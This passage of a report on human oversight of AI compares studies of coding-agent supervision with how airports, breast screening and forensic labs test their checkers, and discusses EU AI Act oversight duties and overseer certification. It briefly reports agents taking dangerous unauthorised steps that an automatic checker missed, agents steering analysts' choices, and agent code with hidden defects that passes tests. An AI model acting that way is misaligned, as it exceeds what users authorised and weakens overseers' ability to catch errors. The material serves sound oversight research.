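On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automatic checker the default for most of its individual and team subscriptions. Many users have stopped approving single commands as a result, so the February figures reflect a way of working that is disappearing. In March, Anthropic reported that the checker had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent took a dangerous step its user had not authorised. Anthropic conceded that anyone who carefully reviewed every action might be worse off with the checker, and it still advises people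 to review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Who succeeds with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at results as well as habits in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript, rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, and judged whether the session had succeeded. A "verified" success also needed firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

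Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Most of the gain came at the bottom of the scale, and expertise beyond a working knowledge of the subject added little. This resembles the early plateau that Ericsson described, but the study compared people with different levels of knowledge rather than following them as they learned. It also measured domain expertise rather than tenure, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

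The comparison is partly circular, because Claude rated users' expertise from the same transcripts that showed how their sessions ended. It based the ratings on how precise the instructions were, what the user asked it to verify, and whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. The same person can look more competent in a session that goes well than in one that goes badly.

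Suppose 100 equally skilled people each have one session, and 30 succeed. The rater labels 80% of the successful users as experts, but only 50% of the others. There are then 59 "experts", 24 of whom succeeded, and 41 "novices", 6 of whom did. The experts' success rate is 41% and the novices' is 15%, even though all 100 people are equally skilled. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, but the rater could still label successful users as experts more often. Testing users' knowledge before the session would remove this problem.

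Success in this study is also different from catching errors. If a user says that a faulty program works, that can help the session count as a verified success. The transcript may look the same whether an overseer missed a hidden flaw or had none to find.

The transcripts also don't show how far the agent shaped what its users wanted. Claude credited users with about 70% of the decisions about what to do. But in the randomised trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code and chose the option it favoured 86% of the time. Anthropic had picked that option at random, so analysts who happened to share the agent's view can't explain so much agreement. The questions had more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake.

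### Finding defects that pass the tests

In the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues separated programming knowledge from experience with agents. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions.

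Beginners in the programming language found and fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages are rough and it could have missed a modest benefit from using agents. Still, it is the most direct evidence so far on whether experience with AI agents helps people catch the agents' errors, and it suggests that domain expertise helps more.

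People's confidence gave little warning that they had left a defect unfixed. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a hidden defect. The time they spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards, while their confidence hardly changed. Everyone got the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

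Alertness also seemed to fade quickly. People fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, people overseeing an agent that is nearly always right will seldom have a reason to look closely.

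### Endoscopists after AI arrived

None of these studies can show whether people lose skills by relying on AI. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Poland, where doctors had used AI to help them spot adenomas in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced the software, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

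Every one of these doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected experience to protect them.

Critics offered other explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that a doctor with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might only have changed their habits. Allan Tucker noted that the endoscopy department went through major changes during the study.

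The fall was also larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers found this surprising, but regression to the mean could produce this pattern. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the overall fall, unless the centres' overall detection rate happened to be unusually high before they introduced the software.

In their reply to letters about the study, the researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials. The reply appears with van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

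By then, a Norwegian team had finished collecting data for its own trial. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

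| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 who had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 who had done more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it but made no clear difference to the experienced ones. When the less experienced group lost the software, its detection rate fell but stayed above its original level, only because three of the doctors with low rates did very few examinations in the last phase. If all seven doctors in the group had gone back to their original rates, the group would have scored 35.8%, almost exactly what it did score.

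Pedersen and colleagues therefore found neither learning nor loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a rate anywhere between about 23%, which would be a fall, and about 31%, which would be a rise. A loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The Norwegian trial also didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres. Earlier trials found that AI helps most with small growths, so doctors may have come to rely on it for the polyps that were left out.

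Training with AI might even make doctors better at working without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI later scored higher on quality measures than conventionally trained ones. But they studied only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

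A loss of skill is different from the immediate effect of having AI switched on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten readers examined breast scans containing cancers that the AI had missed. They typically found 71% of these cancers when working alone and 39% when they could see the AI's prompts. The readers still had the skill, but they used it less when the AI marked nothing.

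### Programmers who learn with AI

A newcomer who relies on AI may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an experiment at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The largest difference in scores was on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill an overseer needs most.

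Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions. The quiz also came too soon to show what anyone would remember months later.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a similar result from Balepur and colleagues. Programmers with a coding agent did better on a first task but understood the code less well. Most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent.

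*Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 users of coding agents, nearly all of whom had been programming for at least eight years. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of the code they worked on, and 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review. Programmers may no longer be able to read all the code they produce. One programmer quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* used to produce a few hundred lines a week and now produces 10,000 to 20,000 with agents.

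### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

More encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A computer model gives them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. For a time, a technical fault fed the model wrong information about some families, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these scores with the ones the model should have given.

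The staff paid attention to the tool, because their decisions changed after the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The errors arose during their normal work with real families and were not planted for a test.

Staff could also hear the caller's account and look up the county's records, so a low score for a family with an alarming history would contradict something they already knew. The theory of expertise predicts that domain experts will be best at catching errors of this kind. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, by contrast, had to look for evidence of a defect, and many never did.

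The hotline study shows that automation bias is not inevitable among people who use a tool every day, at least when they have their own information about each case. It can't show that years in the job were the reason, because it compared cases with wrong scores to cases with right scores, rather than long-serving staff to new staff. It also doesn't show that staff always made the right decision about the child.

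### Does supervising wear away the skill it needs?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less its operator practices, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when the machine fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that companies may use people's approvals to train later systems, so careless approvals could also make the AI worse.

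The argument depends on how much of the original task the person still does. An endoscopist with AI still guides the instrument and watches the same screen, and the Norwegian results suggest that this may be enough to maintain the skill. A programmer who used to write code and now only checks whether it runs has given up much more of the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who work this way get little practice at finding errors.

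How much skill people lose also depends on how much they learned from the original work. Passport staff who seldom learned of their mistakes had gained little skill from years of comparing faces, so they have little to lose if software takes over part of the job. Programmers may lose more, because they used to find out within minutes whether their code ran.

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may focus instead on other work, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and compare it to the use of calculators. But they accept that it becomes unsafe if nobody can manage when the AI is absent or misleading. An overseer has to notice what the AI has missed, so unaided detection is one of the most important skills to keep.

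The evidence for the irony is therefore stronger for people who are still learning than for those who are already skilled. This means today's experienced overseers could be a poor guide to how future ones will perform. A radiologist with 20 years' experience in 2026 spent most of those years reading scans without AI, but one with 20 years' experience in 2046 may never have done so. If experience protects people from an AI system's errors mainly because they once did the work themselves, the same number of years' experience will protect them less in future.

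Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate checks of doctors' performance with and without it. But the less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about eight more patients per hundred when they had AI, so practising without it on a hundred patients could leave about eight of them with an undetected polyp. Van de Sande and colleagues also suggest simulation, which would avoid this risk to patients and let a trainer tell the doctor straight away what they had missed.

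## How other fields test and license their checkers

Airports, breast screening services and crime laboratories regularly test their checkers, and some remove people from the job if they fail. Some count how many cases a checker has read, while others score how many the checker got right.

### Airport screeners

Airport officers decide within seconds whether an X-ray image shows a prohibited item. Suspicious bags go to a second search, typically by hand and with a test for traces of explosives, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*.

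Officers in the European Union need certification for this work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025), whose certification rules took effect in January 2026, requires candidates to take a practical test and either a theory test or an interview. Those who will operate X-ray machines also take a standardised test on images that vary in difficulty and cover every category of prohibited article relevant to the job. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires X-ray operators to recertify at least every three years, which includes another image test. Officers who don't pass within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, lose their entitlement to do the work.

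These rules set no pass mark. They require competence at "an acceptable level" and leave each country to standardise its own process. A security company that is short of staff might want everyone to pass, so any outside body that runs the tests must be independent of security companies and of the instructors who trained the candidates. This protection is incomplete, because the authorities may let instructors run the practical test, and at recertification that test can be replaced by an evaluation of the officer's ordinary work, which the employer could carry out.

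In the certification test sold by CASRA (2019), a Swiss supplier, half of the images contain a prohibited item by default. CASRA calls this ideal for statistical purposes, because a test with few weapons would give little evidence of anyone's ability to find them. But an officer who does well on it may do worse at a checkpoint, where weapons are rare.

Threat image projection tests officers while they work. The machine usually inserts a fictional gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Where officers can't see the actual bags, it can instead show a ready-made image of a bag with a threat inside. The European Commission's rules, as they stood in January 2020, forbade any sign that a fictional threat was coming. If an officer misses one, the system shows them a message along with the threat. If they flag a bag without a fictional threat, a message makes that clear,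 so they know the suspicious object is really in the bag. Officers log in individually, and the system keeps their results for at least a year.

At the European airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, officers caught 88% of the fictional threats. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass an image test before they return to screening.

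The 88% probably overstates the share of real weapons the officers would catch, because some of the fictional weapons look fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic. Sometimes the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of the images of bags. An officer who learns to look for such flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

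Officers can also raise their hit rate by stopping more bags. An officer who catches 88% of the fictional threats and wrongly stops 5% of harmless bags could catch 95% and wrongly stop 12% without getting any better at telling the two apart. An employer who looked only at the hit rate would think the officer had improved.

### Mammography readers

Rules under the Mammography Quality Standards Act require American physicians who read mammograms to have read at least 960 examinations in the previous 24 months. Those who fall short must read some under supervision before they work alone again. The requirement measures volume, not accuracy, so a physician who misses half the cancers can meet it as easily as one who finds nearly all of them. Reading faster also helps physicians meet it, even if it makes them less accurate.

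Britain requires far more practice and also tests accuracy. Readers in the National Health Service's breast screening programme must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, about ten times the American minimum, including at least 1,500 as the first of two readers. In many centres the second reader can see the first reader's decision, so only the first opinion is sure to be independent.

British readers also take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that sends them sets of 60 difficult cases. Typically around 35% of the cases are cancers confirmed by biopsy. The organisers include a normal mammogram only if the woman's next one, three years later, was normal too. As soon as they finish a set, readers see the right answers, with an expert panel's comments on what was visible and whether the woman needed further tests. Once everyone has finished, each reader also learns how they compare with others across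 the country.

PERFORMS flags readers who score far below the rest, rather than setting a fixed pass mark. It takes the range covered by the middle half of scores and sets the cutoff one and a half times that range's width below its lower end. If the middle half of readers found between 80% and 90% of the cancers, for example, the scheme would flag anyone who found fewer than 65%. The organisers then notify the reader and the regional quality assurance office, which can review the reader's work or arrange more training.

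Unlike a fixed pass mark, a relative standard adjusts for an unusually hard set of cases. But if every reader got worse by the same amount, PERFORMS would flag no more of them than before.

A few working readers score very low on the PERFORMS test. Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025) used the test in an international screening trial and report in *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* that 2.7% of readers scored extremely low on finding cancer and 1.8% on recognising that a woman needed no further tests. They consider this a reason to have two people read each mammogram.

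### Announced tests in forensic science

Scurich and Albright (2026) write in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that for many years courts judged forensic examiners by their credentials, including years of practice. Laboratories now need regular proficiency tests to stay accredited, and examiners often cite their results in court. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) said its toxicologists had to pass a yearly test, and that analysts in nearly every American forensic laboratory knew when they were being tested.

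Firearms examiners, who compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases, generally have error rates of 1% or less on tests from Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), a major commercial supplier. But CTS typically designs its tests to be fairly easy for a competent analyst, and its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. The customers are often the laboratories whose staff take the tests, and they have little reason to pay for a test that makes them look bad.

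In 2023, one CTS test produced a very different result. About 280 examiners received bullets from a known gun and had to say whether it had also fired four other bullets. The gun had fired none of them. One bullet was easy to exclude because it came from a different type of gun. On the other three, 19% of the answers were false matches, 32% correct exclusions and 48% "inconclusive".

CTS counted "inconclusive" as correct, partly because it was the most common answer. An examiner could therefore have got full marks on the three difficult bullets by answering "inconclusive" for each. More than a third of the definite answers were wrong.

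When the examiners' professional association looked into the errors, it found that some examiners had assumed at least one bullet must match. One believed their laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers, so chose the nearest definite one. On another test with many false matches, an examiner with more than 30 years' experience admitted to assuming that every sample had a match.

Scurich and Albright argue that the test was also at fault. A gun doesn't mark every bullet equally clearly, so examiners received kits of different difficulty. One laboratory bought two kits and found that the marks in one supported definite answers while those in the other did not. A difference between two examiners' scores may therefore come from their kits. Scurich and Albright would prefer examiners to rate their confidence in every comparison. Signal detection theory could then be used to measure the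 examiners' sensitivity, which would end the argument over how to score "inconclusive".

A second examiner may not catch such errors. One person who declared a false match in 2023 had a colleague check it, but the colleague already knew that person's conclusion and agreed. In a European study of real firearms cases, the odds that a second examiner would disagree were five times higher if they didn't know the first conclusion. Nobody knew the truth in those cases, so the study can't show whether the extra disagreement corrected mistakes.

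### Blind tests slipped into casework

Laboratories can treat a sample differently if they know it is a test. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes how the US Centers for Disease Control compared announced and disguised tests in clinical laboratories. Most of the laboratories got perfect scores on the announced tests. The same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower when the samples arrived with false paperwork as part of the normal workload. For the announced tests, laboratories had used only their most experienced staff, repeated the analysis or sent the sample to another laboratory.

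The Houston laboratory began mixing invented cases into its analysts' work in 2015. The analysts know about the practice but not which cases are invented. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, explain that these tests are in addition to the annual ones required for accreditation. Analysts had completed about 900 of them by the end of 2018, and the managers aimed for them to make up 5% of the workload in each discipline.

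Making the test cases convincing takes a lot of work. The laboratory first had to put case managers between its analysts and the police, because an analyst who could read the police file or call the investigator would soon discover that the crime was invented. Toxicologists noticed that the handwriting on the test forms was neater than that of most police officers, so the staff who prepare the forms now write with their other hand. Bullets fired into a water tank look too clean, so staff have also fired them into other materials, including a cow's liver. One fingerprint specialist still recognised a test because the prints on a crowbar did not match the way people hold one.

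The laboratory's director gives analysts a $10 gift card for each test they spot and collects a dollar for each wrong guess, which is a cheap way to learn what made a test recognisable. Toxicologists recognised fewer than 5% of the first 317 tests, and fingerprint staff recognised 4 of 141.

By the end of 2018, Houston's toxicologists had completed 381 blind tests without an unsatisfactory result. By a standard rule of thumb, this makes a true failure rate above about 1% unlikely. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no unsatisfactory results for firearms examiners in 51 cases up to June 2021, but with so few cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. The examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. Some of the evidence was in poor condition, so caution was often reasonable. But if a laboratory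 never counts "inconclusive" as a failure, an examiner who suspects a test can avoid failing by giving that answer.

A blind test checks the whole laboratory, from the arrival of the evidence to the final report. It can show a court how often reports are wrong, but it is less useful for judging an individual, because a mislabelled tube could cause a failure.

Blind tests can also be expensive. Peterson and Gaensslen (2001), in *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing*, estimated that a national blind programme for DNA laboratories would cost 7 to 50 times as much per test as announced testing. In their first ten trials, one laboratory recognised the test and two never completed it. The Houston laboratory runs its own programme without substantially increasing its budget, but it has a dedicated quality division, which many smaller laboratories lack.

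### Do test scores predict performance at work?

Airports can't easily tell whether their tests predict how well officers catch real weapons, because real weapons are rare and nobody may notice a missed one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* cites evidence that officers who catch more projected threats also do better on a certification test. The two measures therefore support each other, but both use simulated threats.

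Breast screening provides better evidence because missed cancers are usually found later. Researchers compared the PERFORMS test results of 452 readers in England with their work as first readers between 2013 and 2016.

| Measure | Average at work | Average on the test | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as a share of all cases | 0.8% | 22.9% | 0.18 |
| Cases recalled for further tests | 5.3% | 37.5% | 0.15 |
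| Share of recalled cases that were cancer | 16% | 73% | 0.26 |

All three correlations are too large to be chance in a group of this size, but they are weak. With a correlation of 0.18, test scores account for about 3% of the variation in how many cancers readers find at work. *The relationship between real life breast screening and an annual self-assessment scheme*, an earlier study of just over 40 readers in one region, also found a positive link.

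The correlations are low partly because records of real work are themselves a poor measure of skill. The comparison included only readers who had been first reader for at least 4,500 women over the three years. A reader at that minimum would find about 35 cancers, and luck would typically change that number by about 6 in either direction. If everyone had read only the minimum, luck would explain roughly 70% of the differences between readers' detection rates.

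Unreliable measures lower a correlation in a predictable way:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{test}} \times R_{\text{work}}}$$

where each R is a measure's reliability. With luck explaining about 70% of the differences, the reliability of the work record would be about 0.3. If the reliability of the test were 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.18 would correspond to a true one of nearly 0.4. Most readers probably did more than the minimum, which would make their records more reliable and the true correlation lower. Even 0.4 would be too weak to rank individual readers with any confidence.

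The test was more useful for finding weak readers as a group. PERFORMS had flagged 56 of the 452 readers at least once. At work, the flagged readers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others. In 5,000 women, the difference is three or four cancers, although the second reader would probably have found some of them. The flagged readers recalled about as many women as the others, so they seem to have found fewer cancers because they were worse at spotting them, rather than because they were more reluctant to recall women.

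The two groups still overlapped a great deal. The best flagged reader found 11.0 cancers per 1,000 women, while the worst reader without a flag found 2.2. A flag is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a reader's work, but not enough on its own to dismiss them. The comparison may also have left out some weak readers, because 124 of the 706 people invited did not agree to share their records.

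Recall rates had the weakest correlation, perhaps partly because of the test itself. Readers know that no real woman will have to come back for a biopsy because of their answer, so they may recall more freely than usual. If they all did this to the same extent, the scores would still show who recalls more than their colleagues. Similarly, if the special care that clinical laboratories took over announced tests raised every score by 27 points, the laboratories would still be ranked correctly, but if only some took special care, the ranking would be wrong too.

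Despite these weaknesses, a test shows how well someone reads mammograms much sooner than a work record does. Some missed cancers take years to appear, and a poor reader could keep missing others in the meantime. One PERFORMS set contains about 20 cancers, more than half the number that a reader with the minimum caseload would find in three years as first reader. A clinic could also test applicants before they start reading patients' mammograms.

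## How overseers of AI are chosen now, and how they could be certified

The European Union will soon require the people who oversee high-risk AI to be competent. But it has no test for them like the image test airport screeners take, so employers will largely decide who is competent.

### What European law requires

The AI Act gives separate duties to the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The current text of *Article 14*, published online by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggested that awareness may not be enough.

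The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as hospitals, to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It doesn't define competence, name a test or require any number of years' experience, so a hospital could appoint its longest-serving radiologist or the one who did best in an examination. Many companies have weaker evidence than either. According to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

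The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Requiring a second person stops more false matches but also blocks more true ones. If each reviewer caught 80% of false matches and failed to confirm a third of true ones, roughly as the volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues did, and their mistakes were independent, only 4% of false matches would get past both reviewers, but one or both would fail to confirm 56% of true matches. More false matches would get through in practice, because a close lookalike tends to fool both people.

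Article 4, on AI literacy, used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, on the grounds that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller ones most. The new article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds that providers and deployers need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

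An employer can therefore comply with Article 4 by running a course, even if no one learns from it. The half-day face-matching course for Australian government staff would have counted as training in this sense, but it did not make them more accurate. However, the 2026 amendments did not change the separate duty in Article 26 to assign competent overseers, and a certificate of attendance may not be enough to satisfy it.

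The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed Articles 14 and 26. Both will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI for listed sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission must also issue guidelines on both articles, in which it could explain what evidence of competence it expects.

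### Draft standards and rules elsewhere

Companies often show that they comply with EU product rules by following a technical standard. European standards bodies are drafting one on human oversight, and its contents list appears in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN. One clause is headed "Testing for automation bias", which is the closest any of these texts comes to a test of overseers. The clause shares a page with several others, so it is very unlikely to set out a full examination. The only clause on reviewers' competency is in the part about remote biometric identification.

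According to DIN, the standard is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. The test may therefore check the system's design, such as whether its screens encourage people to accept everything, rather than examine each overseer. Public consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, and the text may still change. Spain's national AI agency has published its own recommendations on oversight for use until the European standards are ready, and describes them as subject to continual review (AESIA, 2025).

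An international draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), offers guidance to organisations of every kind. Standards bodies can also define competence for a particular job. A European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), planned for publication in July 2027, does so for people who advise on the ethics of AI.

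In its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organisations to define, assess and document their oversight processes, according to Speeki's *Human oversight in the age of AI agents*. An organisation could assess a process without scoring any of the people in it. The White House Office of Management and Budget went further in a 2025 memorandum, which told federal agencies to train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI but let the agencies choose the form of the assessment.

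*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa require human involvement in some automated decisions, though less specifically than the EU does. It also argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily check whether oversight is effective. An inspector can press a stop button to confirm that it works, but would need an experiment to find out whether an overseer would press it at the right moment.

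### How AI laboratories choose their graders

AI laboratories hire people to judge their models' answers, either to train the models or to evaluate them. These graders can't stop a system while it is running, so they are not overseers in the full sense, but choosing them raises the same problem of whose judgement to trust.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI screened the contractors who helped to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers measured how often they agreed with the applicants' choices. Applicants also answered delicate requests, and the researchers marked these answers out of 7. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers and a mark of 6. OpenAI hired about 40 people.

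The contractors who had passed the screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time when comparing answers. A second group, whom OpenAI hired through the same companies without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore did not visibly make people more consistent, but it may have improved how they handled sensitive text, which was much of its purpose.

At about the same time, Anthropic instead chose crowdworkers mainly by the quality of their writing, as *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports. Anthropic's researchers agreed with these workers' preferences only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

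As models improved, the laboratories turned to people with professional credentials. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues recruited experts who had at least 4 years' experience in their occupation and averaged 14. Candidates also needed a CV with signs of recognition and promotion, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz after training. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical conversations, Arora, Wei and colleagues worked with 262 physicians who had between them practised in 60 countries.

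The experts in *GDPval* compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them, and they agreed with one another 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The 71% is not directly comparable with the InstructGPT contractors' 72.6%, because the work in *GDPval* was far more complex and the scoring was different. Still, even with long experience and careful recruitment, the experts did not share a single view of what good work looks like.

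Agreement between graders is also a poor substitute for the share of errors each one catches. Two graders who both accept a false but fluent report agree perfectly, while a grader who alone notices the error lowers the agreement rate. Agreement may be the best measure for matters of taste, such as which of two letters reads better. When an answer is plainly right or wrong, an examiner can score each grader against the truth.

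### What a certificate should cover

The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* argues that rules should require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override an AI system, not just to be present. A certificate could show that a reviewer has this ability. For the hospital tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, the certificate would name the task, the tool and its version.

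A certificate for overseers should specify the working conditions it covers. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Someone who can find an error in five minutes may miss it in 15 seconds, so passing an examination without a time limit would be weak evidence that a person could do such a job.

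Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails. At the next, the person detects the system's errors. At the most demanding, the person and the system together do better than either alone. A test in which candidates accept or reject the tool's outputs measures error detection. The examiner could add some scans without AI output to test whether candidates could take over. Comparing their results with and without AI output would also reveal automation bias, for example if a radiologist found 85% of bleeds alone but only 60% of equally difficult ones that the tool had marked as clear.

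### Where the errors come from

The examiner needs a supply of wrong outputs, sorted by kind. For the head-scan tool, these might include large bleeds it missed, faint bleeds it missed, and shadows it mistook for blood. A single catch rate could hide a serious weakness, because a candidate might catch every large bleed and almost none of the faint ones.

Artificial errors may not resemble real ones, as happened with the badly projected threats shown to airport officers. The safest source of test cases is the tool's own past errors. A hospital could collect scans that the tool misread and that a second scan or an operation later clarified. But this collection would contain only errors that somebody eventually noticed. If it leaves out the errors that are hardest to notice, candidates' scores will be too high.

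Another method is to alter a correct output. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had contractors insert subtle faults into code written by ChatGPT and describe them, so the researchers knew what a good reviewer should find. They also used faults that the model had produced unaided, so the test wasn't limited to the kinds of mistake people think of inserting. An AI critic caught more faults than people OpenAI had paid to review the code.

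An employer could check whether overseers who catch more planted errors also catch more real ones by having a second person recheck outputs the overseers had accepted. This would be slow. Suppose 2% of the tool's outputs are wrong, and an overseer catches 80% of those errors and rejects 5% of the sound outputs. Of every 1,000 outputs, the overseer would accept about 935, and only 4 of those would be wrong. Finding 40 real misses would mean rechecking more than 9,000 accepted outputs, so the employer would probably have to combine the results of many overseers.

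### How many errors a test needs

If 2% of outputs are wrong, an overseer has to check 5,000 of them to see 100 errors, which takes 100 working days at 50 outputs a day. In a test where 20% of outputs are wrong, a candidate sees 100 errors in 500 outputs, which takes a little over eight hours at a minute each. The test is less realistic, though, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common.

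A shorter test leaves too much to luck. If a candidate catches a share p of n planted errors, a standard 95% interval for their true catch rate (Wilson's method) runs between

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96. Three candidates who each catch 80% of the errors can have very different intervals.

| Errors caught | 95% interval for the true catch rate |
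|---|---|
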